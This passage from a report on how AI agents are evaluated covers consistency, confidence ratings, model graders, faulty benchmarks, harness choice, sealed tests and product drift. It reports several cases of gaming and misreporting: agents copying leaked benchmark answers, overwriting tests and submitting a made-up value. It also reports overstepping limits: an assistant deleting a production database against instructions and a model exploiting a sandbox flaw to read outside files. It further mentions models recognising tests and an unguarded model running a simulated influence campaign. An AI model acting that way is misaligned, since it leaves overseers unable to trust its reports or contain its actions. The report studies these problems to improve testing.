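The fault test may have been too easy. It triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software itself then retries each failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return a fault that the agent had to handle. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes covered only some of what agents meet in practice. For example, the changes did not include a developer replacing a tool with a new version.

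Rabanser and colleagues think reliability may have improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA because structured customer-service work makes consistent behavior easier, while open-ended tasks allow more kinds of failure. They caution that the benchmarks' difficulty or the way they ran the tests may also have contributed. GAIA's tasks use the live web, which can change between runs, and the researchers used a different harness for each benchmark. Comparing two benchmarks cannot show how much each of these factors mattered. A better test would use the same tasks throughout and vary only how much freedom the agent has in carrying them out.

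### Can an agent tell which tasks it will fail?

An unreliable agent is much easier to use if it flags the jobs it has probably got wrong. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each one to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task, then measured two qualities of the ratings.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on each of 60 jobs and gets 45 (75%) right, then is 60% confident on each of another 40 and gets 22 (55%) right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, which average 11 points when weighted by the number of jobs, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. GPT-5.5 also scored 0.89 on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence ratings were off by an average of 67 points.

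Discrimination is the ability to rate successes higher than failures. The researchers measured it by AUROC, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A well-calibrated agent can have no discrimination. If it gets 80% of jobs right and rates every job at 80%, its ratings are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the failures. GPT-5.5's ratings were not much more informative than this. The researchers measured overall predictability with a Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 (higher is better). An agent with the same accuracy that rated every job at 79.5% would have scored 0.837.

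Weak discrimination matters when a person has time to check only some of the work. If 200 of 1,000 jobs have failed and a reviewer checks the 200 with the lowest ratings, perfect discrimination would let them find every failure. They would find only about 40 if the ratings were no better than chance, and a fifth of the unchecked jobs would still be wrong. At GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.720, they would find about 80 failures and miss the other 120, assuming that the ratings of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

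Calibration has improved in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the simulated customer's reactions in τ-bench may give an agent a hint about whether it has succeeded, but an open-ended task may not provide such a hint.

Ratings given after a run also come too late for some jobs. A rating can prompt someone to check a spreadsheet before using it, but it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent. To prevent such an email, the agent would need to predict failure before it acted, which is a harder problem that this study did not test.

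### Would a capable enough agent make these measures redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that raising accuracy is not enough, even though a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent. Current agents are far from perfect, they say, and will probably stay that way on benchmarks because researchers keep creating harder ones as agents improve. An agent that always fails the same identifiable tasks is also easier to repair than an equally accurate agent that fails unpredictably.

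Only a very high average success rate guarantees that an agent completes most tasks every time. If an agent averages 99% over 12 runs of each task, it must complete at least 88% of the tasks in all 12 runs, because failures in 1% of runs can affect at most 12% of tasks. If it averages 62.5%, the share of tasks it completes in all 12 runs (pass^12) could be anywhere from 0 to 62.5%.

ShellBench gives the objection more support than the Princeton study does. Averaged over all its models, 62% of successful runs were on tasks that the agent passed all three times. The figure was 78% for GPT-6 Astra and 36% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the weakest models. On this measure, repeatability rises substantially with capability. By the Princeton formula, GPT-6 Astra would score 0.77 and the average agent 0.70. The difference is much smaller because the formula also counts consistent failure as consistency,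 which raises the scores of weak agents.

Whether reliability lags behind accuracy therefore depends partly on what counts as reliable. Someone deciding whether to hand over a job cares more about repeated success, and better models have improved on that measure. Repeated tests are still necessary, however. GPT-6.1 Sol had a higher average than GPT-6.2 Astra (61.4% against 58.8%) but passed slightly fewer tasks all three times (45.8% against 46.7%). The second difference is small enough to be chance, but a buyer comparing only the averages would not have known that the two models were so close in repeated success.

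### When variety is useful

Another objection is that users sometimes want an agent to behave differently each time. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ten ideas would be consistent but not very useful. An agent that tries several approaches may also get past an obstacle that would stop an agent with a fixed routine. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and let testers leave out or give less weight to any measure that conflicts with an agent's purpose.

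This objection applies much more to some of the measures than to others. An agent that suggests a different good restaurant every Friday hasn't failed, so its outcome consistency is still 1. It would score lower only on the measures that compare its actions. Those measures can still matter for bookkeeping, where an auditor may want the same procedure every month.

A generalist agent gets some requests that call for variety and others that call for repeatability. A developer can choose a low temperature and strict consistency targets for a bookkeeping agent, and a higher temperature and looser targets for a brainstorming tool. But a generalist agent may have to plan a birthday party and then reconcile the receipts. A single consistency score for the whole product does not show whether its party ideas vary and its reconciliations are repeatable.

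## How can anyone tell whether an open-ended task was done correctly?

The pass rates in the previous sections all depend on a grader, and some tasks are easy to grade. In SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems from GitHub, an agent receives a software project with a bug and writes a fix. Epoch AI explains that the grader then runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and the tests that passed before, which should still pass.

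Few errands come with such tests. Users often leave part of the goal unstated, such as which facts to leave out of a reply to a landlord. Many replies could be good, so the grader cannot compare the agent's reply with a single correct one. The result may also take months to appear. If an agent disputes a phone bill, the refund may come next quarter or not at all, and a mistake in a tax return may surface only in an audit. A grader that decides at the end of the run can judge only whether the dispute letter or tax return looks right.

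The developer of a narrow agent can choose tasks that are easy to check, or write one checker and use it for every job. The developer of a generalist agent can do neither, because users choose the tasks. Koc and colleagues used a model to judge 90 of ShellBench's 100 tasks because most everyday requests are for something like a note, a reply or an edited file. The median request in those 90 tasks was 43 words long, so the agent had to use the files to work out much of what the user wanted.

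Even code that passes its tests may not be what its users need. METR (2026) studied agents' fixes for SWE-bench Verified. According to the technology news site The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR (2025) had already noted that some goals, such as good documentation, are hard to score automatically.

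### What each kind of grader misses

A final-state check compares the files, database or settings at the end of a run with what the task required. It doesn't depend on the agent's account, which *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out is the easiest evidence for an agent to fake. But the tester has to foresee every acceptable result. If the receipts agent marks disputed rows in a new column, a check that looks for colored rows will wrongly fail the run.

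Written criteria are more flexible. A criterion such as "the note names one restaurant" allows any wording, but a list of criteria covers only what its writer thought of. The list can also be very strict when a run has to meet every criterion. An agent that independently meets each of nine criteria 95% of the time will pass only 63% of its runs (0.95⁹).

Someone or something still has to decide whether the work meets each criterion. A model can do this quickly for thousands of runs, but it makes mistakes and may give different verdicts on the same work.

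Human experts are best placed to notice unwritten requirements, as the maintainers did in METR's study, but they are slow. If a person needed ten minutes to grade each run, grading ShellBench's 84,600 runs would take about seven years of full-time work. Experts also disagree. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), two experts independently rated the same answers from an agent. Their ratings averaged 76.67 and differed by an average of 10.67 points.

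### How often do model judges agree with people?

Koc and colleagues had people repeat 290 of the judge's decisions on single criteria without seeing its verdicts. The people reached a usable answer on 278, and the judge had given the same answer on 250 of those (89.9%).

Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. The judge passed 71% of the 278 criteria and the people passed 73%, so two graders who passed work at random at those rates would have agreed about 60% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

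κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.899 − 0.596) ÷ (1 − 0.596) = 0.75.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Other studies found similar or better agreement. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested phone agents that had to follow a user's preferences. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), psychologists scored how closely agents' runs followed particular values. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave the judge grading notes for each subgoal of a task.

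| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | Single criteria, everyday tasks | 89.9% | 0.75 |
| *iPrefBench* | Single criteria, phone tasks | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| *iPrefBench* | Success on whole phone tasks | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Single subgoals | not given | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *Agent-ValueBench* | Rubric items scored 0, 1 or 2 | 91.8% | not given |

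Judges agree less with people when the question is vaguer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between its judge and people on whether agents' final results were accurate, but 0.48 on whether the agents' plans for validating those results were sound. People also agreed less with each other about the plans, so judge error does not fully explain the lower figure.

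Judges also vary in whether they are too lenient or too strict. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, the judge was too lenient in 79 of its 148 disagreements with people and too strict in 69. In *Agent-ValueBench*, the judge's most common mistake was giving full credit for a criterion that the agent had only partly met. In ShellBench, people confirmed 94% of the judge's passes but only 80% of its fails. Wrong fails matter more there because one is enough to fail a whole run. On safety criteria, people confirmed only 10 of 17 fails, so some of the safety violations reported earlier are probably grading mistakes. They also overturned 3 of the judge's 84 safety passes, so the judge missed some real violations.

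It is hard to tell from these figures how often the judge is right about a whole task. If each pass had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, a run with nine passes would have all nine right only 57% of the time. But in *iPrefBench*, agreement was slightly higher on whole tasks than on single criteria. This can happen if the mistakes are concentrated in a few runs or occur in runs that fail for other reasons. Koc and colleagues did not compare grades for whole tasks, so the accuracy of ShellBench's pass rates is uncertain.

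### Did the agents fail to choose dinner?

The ShellBench restaurant task described earlier shows how much one criterion can affect a pass rate. The user wants a short text note that recommends one place for Zainab's dinner that evening, rules out the near misses and gives "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call".

The agent has 180 files to work from. In a group chat, Zainab says she leaves Shoreditch at 6:20 and has to be back online by 8:45. One of the four diners can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and the group wants to keep to its usual spending. Marlowe Bistro is closed for a private event, and Baan Thai's free table is at a different branch. Kesar Kitchen has confirmed a table for four at 7:15 and noted both allergies, and a voucher brings the bill down to what the group usually spends.

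The results in the November release were much the same as the December counts given earlier. Koc reports that 522 of 531 attempts (98%) chose the right restaurant and 152 (29%) met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only the criterion on naming the files, and without it 483 (91%) would have passed.

Koc takes this as evidence that agents can find the right information and still fail to preserve it in the final answer. The file names are also evidence that the agent did the work. The booking email alone gives the restaurant, the time, the allergies and the voucher, so an agent could have picked Kesar Kitchen without checking what the group usually spends.

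But the grader required five sources by name: the chat, Zainab's travel calendar, the record of past bills, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. The request doesn't say how many files to name, and a careful person might have considered only the booking and the past bills decisive. A note that named four of the five failed, just like a note that named none. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from these counts which files an agent read or why it left one out, so the counts don't show that agents lost track of the evidence.

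Mistakes by the judge probably explain only a small part of the result. If people overturned a fifth of the 331 fails, in line with the judge's overall record, the pass rate would rise from 29% to 41%.

The agents therefore chose the restaurant very reliably but did not reliably document the choice to this rubric's standard. A user who just wanted dinner would care about the 98%, but one who had to justify the cost to an employer would care more about the 29%.

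### Faults in the benchmarks themselves

Sometimes the task or its answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared agents on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, they left out 24 in which a 2025 review by Cuadron and others had found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Without those tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents. Their confidence ratings also looked more realistic, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

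Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, presented in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, to help developers find such faults. It covers whether an agent can complete each task only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and whether the grader passes only runs that completed the task. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven fell short on the first point and seven on the second. They also measured how far some of the faults could distort scores.

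| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Grader accepts padded or empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
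| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The first two figures are worst cases. An agent that did nothing would score 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, but an agent that actually attempted every task would gain less from the fault.

Faulty benchmark tasks were still common in 2026. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would rise if the flagged tasks had been rejecting good work, but they could also rise if the agent tended to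 flag hard tasks. The researchers also checked 11 of the agent's findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand, and only eight were fully correct.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models and people review 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the grader had rejected good work, such as a correct list of book recommendations. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, as with a question about the battery of a virtual computer that had no battery. If 10.7% of an agent's failed runs were wrongly rejected, correcting them would raise a score of 60% by about four points. Dong and colleagues did not review runs scored as successes, so their audit does not measure how much bad work the graders accepted.

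OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some of its tests were faulty and partly because the answers had leaked. The company had helped to fix the original benchmark's tasks in 2024, as it describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It later examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the benchmark, so an agent could write a correct fix for every problem and still fail about one in six.

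The people who built these benchmarks could study a fixed set of tasks for months, but a grader for a request that a user has just made wouldn't get that kind of review.

### The right result, with damage elsewhere

Suppose the receipts agent reconciles the spreadsheet correctly but deletes each receipt after reading it, or sends the accountant the whole folder, including medical bills. A grader that checks only the totals would pass both runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

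Zhu and colleagues advise testers to check what an agent should have left alone as well as what it should have changed. SWE-bench Verified partly does this by checking that tests that passed before the fix still pass. For a generalist agent, the check has to cover everything the agent can reach, which may include email, calendars, payments and its own memory. The tester also has to decide which changes are harmless, such as a new log entry.

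Even a complete comparison of the files before and after a run can miss some damage. An agent might paste a private address into a web search, or turn off a backup and turn it back on before the run ends. Only a record of its actions would reveal these. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, therefore checks both the actions and the resulting files, which reveals failures that tests of an agent's replies often miss. But because it uses a simulated network, its ability to detect harm to outside services is limited.

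Judging the actions is harder than judging the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that a run on a computer can take hundreds of steps and that each step's meaning depends on the earlier ones. Deleting a file may be a disaster or a routine cleanup, depending on whether the agent made a copy 50 steps earlier.

### Why more attempts may not help

A high pass@k helps only if the agent or its user can tell which attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues define the verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate when the agent must choose an attempt itself.

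In experiments by Li and colleagues, going from one attempt to four raised pass@k by about 50% on average. They then had the models judge each attempt separately, compare attempts in pairs or take the most common answer. All three methods fell short of pass@k, and results sometimes got worse with more attempts. GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally did worse than models judging their own work. Li and colleagues suggest this is because a model can follow its own reasoning more easily. But they scored self-judgment only on correct attempts, so a model that marked all its attempts correct would also have done well.

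A weak judge limits what extra attempts can achieve. Let p be the probability that an attempt is good, a the probability that the judge accepts a good attempt and b the probability that it accepts a bad one. If the agent keeps trying until the judge accepts an attempt, then

probability that the accepted attempt is good = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b).

If 40% of an agent's attempts are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones, then 75% of the accepted attempts are correct. The agent's success rate cannot rise above 75%, however many attempts it makes, while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, approaches 100%. On a harder task where only 5% of attempts are correct, the same checker limits the success rate to 19%, even though 50 attempts would include a correct one 92% of the time.

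The formula assumes the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always overlooks a certain kind of error, extra attempts give the agent more chances to make that error and get it accepted. Zhang, Bai and colleagues describe a similar danger in AI systems that improve themselves by keeping whichever version scores best. If the grader has a flaw, such a system gets better at exploiting it instead of doing the task.

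Checking is sometimes much easier than doing the work. A user can quickly see that one flight is cheaper than another on the same dates. But to check the dinner recommendation properly, they would have to read many of the files they wanted the agent to read for them.

Developers could have a model write a new grader for each request. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested this by giving a model a task and its starting files, but no correct solution and no attempts to grade. With their best method, agreement between the new graders and the official ones, measured by kappa, was 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on software repairs and 0.47 on command-line work. The generated graders erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which is safer than accepting wrong ones but would give users many false alarms. The customer-service tasks also included their author's statement of what each was meant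 to test, which a user's request would not include.

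## Why do developers test a different version from the one people use?

Even if a grader judges every run correctly, the score may not apply to the product, because the tested agent often differs from the one people use. Suppose the developer of the receipts agent gives it a fake mailbox, tells it to finish with a single number for the grader and switches off the step that asks for approval. These changes make the test safe and easy to score, but customers use the agent without them.

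Developers change an agent before testing it for three main reasons: to fit it to a benchmark's tools and answer format, to isolate it from the real world so that runs are safe and repeatable, and to see the most it can do without its safeguards.

### Agents fitted to a benchmark

Many benchmarks require answers in a fixed format and supply their own tools, and a commercial agent may not work with either. Researchers who compare models also want one harness that can run all of them. So they often write a new harness for the benchmark, or an adapter that connects an existing harness to it.

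Changing only the adapter can greatly change a harness's score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who saw only the lower score would have blamed the harness for the adapter's poor connection.

STeP, the web agent with hand-written procedures for WebArena's sites, is an older and more extreme case of fitting. It scored 35.8%, more than double the best agent's score in the original WebArena paper. But one job could use those procedures dozens of times, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that even a small chance of each one failing would add up. If each job used 24 procedures, and each procedure had an independent 1% chance of being out of date, 21% of jobs would fail.

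Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, measured how much it helps to fit a harness to a benchmark. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks they ran the same models in a harness written for that benchmark and in a general one that they used unchanged on every benchmark. The benchmark-specific harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified. The general harness was usually cheaper.

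A score from a benchmark-specific harness therefore measures what a model can do with help designed for the task, not how it will perform in a general assistant, where it usually did worse in these comparisons. However, on Princeton University's *HAL*, the team's public leaderboard, the general harness holds the top three places on GAIA, the set of open-ended assistant questions, and shares first place on τ-bench's airline tasks. Those rankings mix different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the harness.

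### The CORE-Bench case

The Princeton team used a harness called CORE-Agent for CORE-Bench, and its prompts guide a model through the kind of work the benchmark tests. In the benchmark's hardest version, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 42% of the 45 CORE-Bench tasks right when it ran in CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and it scored 78% (Kapoor, 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*).

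Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting good answers. Some differed from the official answer by a tiny rounding error, and others followed a valid reading of an ambiguous question. The Princeton team confirmed problems in eight tasks and removed a ninth, which had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The score rose to 95%. These problems had mattered less when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents scored only about 20% and rarely got far enough to run into them.

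About two-thirds of the rise from 42% to 95% came with the new harness, and the rest came from regrading. But the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for the Claude Code run. The grader may also have rejected some correct answers from CORE-Agent, so comparing 42% with 95% probably exaggerates the effect of the harness.

The same change of harness affected other Claude models very differently.

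| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run of the benchmark, so Opus 4.1's nine-point drop, a difference of four tasks, could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 gained 16 tasks, which is far too many to plausibly be due to chance.

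Kapoor was unsure of the cause but suggested two possibilities. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

Later results complicate both explanations. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the benchmark's tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer the agent could read from a file already in the folder. They repaired or removed these tasks and added new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 8 (three tasks), although the model's reasoning settings also differed between the two harnesses.

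Changing the harness had opposite effects on two newer models tested on the same 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 95% in Codex and only 51% in CORE-Agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% in Claude Code and 100% in CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent, the old harness, evidently did not hold back every strong model.

The run logs help explain GPT-5.4's low score. In CORE-Agent, the model read the answer from an image of a figure in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex. Across the models tested, reading a figure worked 93% of the time after the paper's code ran cleanly, but only about half the time after the agent gave up on the original code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to such failures.

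The original 42% was therefore a low estimate of how well Opus 4.5 could do in CORE-Agent. It did not measure how well the same model would do in Claude Code, which people actually use. Kapoor argues that companies should always name the harness when they publish a score, and notes that most do not.

### Why harness averages can hide large differences

Koc and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In the December update of ShellBench, the averages for its five harnesses ranged only from 42.2% to 44.7%. They are close partly because a harness that helps one model may hurt another, as with these two.

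| Model | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Average of the two | 46.7% | 47.0% |

The choice of harness changes each model's score by nine points or more, although the bottom row alone would suggest that it made no difference. For the median model in ShellBench, the best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart. Among the five strongest models the figure was 9.6, more than the typical 7.9-point gap between the best and worst of those models in a single harness. Each score comes from 900 attempts, so if all five harnesses were equally good, chance would put the best and worst less than four points apart on average.

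Averaging does not explain everything, because Claude Code's average score across the four Claude models above was also about 14 points higher than CORE-Agent's. These two harnesses were less alike than the five in ShellBench, which people use for all sorts of work, because CORE-Agent was a research tool for one benchmark. Switching from a test version to a product can therefore make a large difference, even if switching between two mature products makes little.

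Liu and Han checked how much of a harness's apparent effect is chance. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered 13% of the results, and so did rerunning the same agent. No harness was best for every model.

Some pairs of model and harness did show large effects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in the harness OpenCode than in a minimal one called mini-SWE-agent. Qwen3.8-27B, on a larger set of easier tasks, scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. OpenCode did not continue replies that had reached a length limit, which probably explains much of that loss.

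Choosing the harness made by a model's own developer does not reliably produce the best score. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that proprietary models perform best in their makers' own software. But in ShellBench, only two of the eight Anthropic and OpenAI models scored highest in their developer's harness (Claude Code or Codex). With five harnesses to choose from, one or two would be expected by chance.

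### What the run logs revealed

A score also depends on how the agent got its answers. The Princeton team used a language model to search 1,634 run logs from three benchmarks for shortcuts, broken tools and ignored instructions. The team then checked a sample of the model's findings by hand.

*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports eight cases in which an agent found the official answer online while working on AssistantBench, which sets research tasks on the open web. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw the benchmark's dataset in its search results and opened the page to get the answer. Kirgis also describes a run in which DeepSeek V3 failed to open a file it needed to reproduce a paper's result and submitted a made-up value.

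Other problems made scores too low. In about 40% of failed tasks, an agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find the information, but the harness's instructions were to give an answer and mark it as false. Some agents returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

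The harness itself can leak test tasks to the model. One harness in τ-bench's official code included real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues later examined τ-bench's airline tasks more closely in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). They estimate that faulty and ambiguous tasks caused the benchmark to understate leading agents' pass^5, the share of tasks completed in all five runs, by nearly 50%. The logs also contained failures that would be serious in a real business. In the earlier study, for example, agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

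### Sealed and simulated tests

Developers can prevent some of these problems by controlling what an agent can reach. A simulated bank lets an agent make payments without spending anyone's money. A saved copy of a website stays the same from one run to the next, and blocking a website stops the agent from looking up the test answers there.

Liu and Han show why coding tests need such controls. In their early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the existing fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off all network access except to the model. OpenCode then stopped working properly, because its search tools download a program when an agent first uses them, so they installed that program in advance. Cutting off access made the test fairer, but it also meant that the test no longer used OpenCode exactly as its developers ship it.

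Tests without internet access indicate how often an agent can repair software using only the project's files. A company needs to know this about its private code, which has no published repair to copy. The results do not show how often the agent would succeed on a public project with internet access. It might do better by copying an official repair, which is a sensible way to fix a bug, or it might follow bad advice from a website.

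Some tests need the web, so developers block particular pages instead. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. An improved check of runs by several agents working together found 11 problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran these problems again, and the agents still solved eight. The overall score fell slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. The correction makes the score better evidence of search ability, but only on questions whose leaks Anthropic has found.

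Simulated services can also leave out the problems that occur in real ones. If a fake mail server accepts large attachments and the accountant's real one rejects them, the receipts agent could pass the test and then fail every month in use. A more realistic simulation would copy the real service's known faults, but it would still lack any that nobody has recorded.

A sealed test environment can also fail to contain the model. During outside testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its alignment tests.

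### Versions without safeguards

A developer cannot learn much about how dangerous a model could be from a version that refuses to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of the models, describes how the company deals with this problem. The two products use the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes those blocks for vetted customers. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version from training, which has no safeguards.

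In one test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran an influence campaign by itself and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were simulated and the test seemed too easy to reveal the model's limits.

The result is evidence that the underlying model can do much of the work of such a campaign in a simulation. It does not show that Fable 5.1 would agree to do this work, or that the campaign would persuade real people.

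If testers try hard to get the unguarded version to do something dangerous and it can't, the public version almost certainly can't either. This assumes that the testers gave the model good tools and enough time, since a criminal with a better harness could get it to do something it failed to do in testing. If the unguarded version succeeds, the risk to the public depends on whether the safeguards work, which testers have to examine separately.

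OpenAI also leaves out part of the product in some of its tests. It ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model without the product's additional safeguards, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The results show whether the model itself responds safely. They give a cautious estimate of the product's safety, because the safeguards may catch requests that the model should have refused. But they can't show how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

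For a user, a blocked request is a failed one. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless work to leave a wide safety margin. The earlier Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early data, in which more than 95% of sessions never used the older model and performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

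A test of Mythos 5 was therefore a good guide to most sessions with Fable 5. It was a worse guide for people whose work often triggered the filters, such as security engineers, who might have reached the older model every day.

Ordinary instructions can also change the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its website claude.ai, where the standard prompt includes safety instructions, than in tests without that prompt. A company that builds an agent on the model with a different prompt can't assume it will get the same improvement.

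### When the product changes after the test

Even a test of the exact product goes out of date when the product's model, tools or prompts change, which engineers call drift.

Harnesses change especially fast. Liu and Han cite research that found that popular ones had more than two releases a day, mostly with changes to prompts, tools and the handling of long histories. Their own Claude Code runs used versions between 2.1.259 and 2.1.280. ShellBench, which began its runs in November, used 2.1.292.

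The model can change without the agent's developer knowing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, but kept its name. Services that pass requests to several providers could also supply versions that store the weights with different precision. OpenAI also removed a setting from its interface, and several agent harnesses stopped working.

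Developers also put models into new products after testing them. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. On September 29 it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model and that OpenAI describes as built to handle everything. The earlier tests of the model are relevant to dots, but they could not show how an always-on agent would use its tools and permissions.

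Many changes probably do little harm to the success rate. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, all run with the same model. The score did not improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled, so a user would have noticed higher bills long before any change in the quality of the work.

A developer cannot know which changes are harmless without testing again. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch gradual or unannounced declines. Each test needs many tasks to detect a decline reliably. Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks has only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points, while one on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points.

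Running 445 tasks for each of two releases a day would take 890 runs. Koc and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra's average attempt costs $1.10, so this would cost about $980 a day. A large company could easily afford that, but the test would usually miss a two-point decline in the success rate. If the agent had been succeeding 95% of the time, that decline would mean 40% more failures.

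## How do deliberate attacks change what testing can show?

The failures described so far happen by accident, but an attacker causes them on purpose by looking for the input the agent handles worst. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads.

### How prompt injection works

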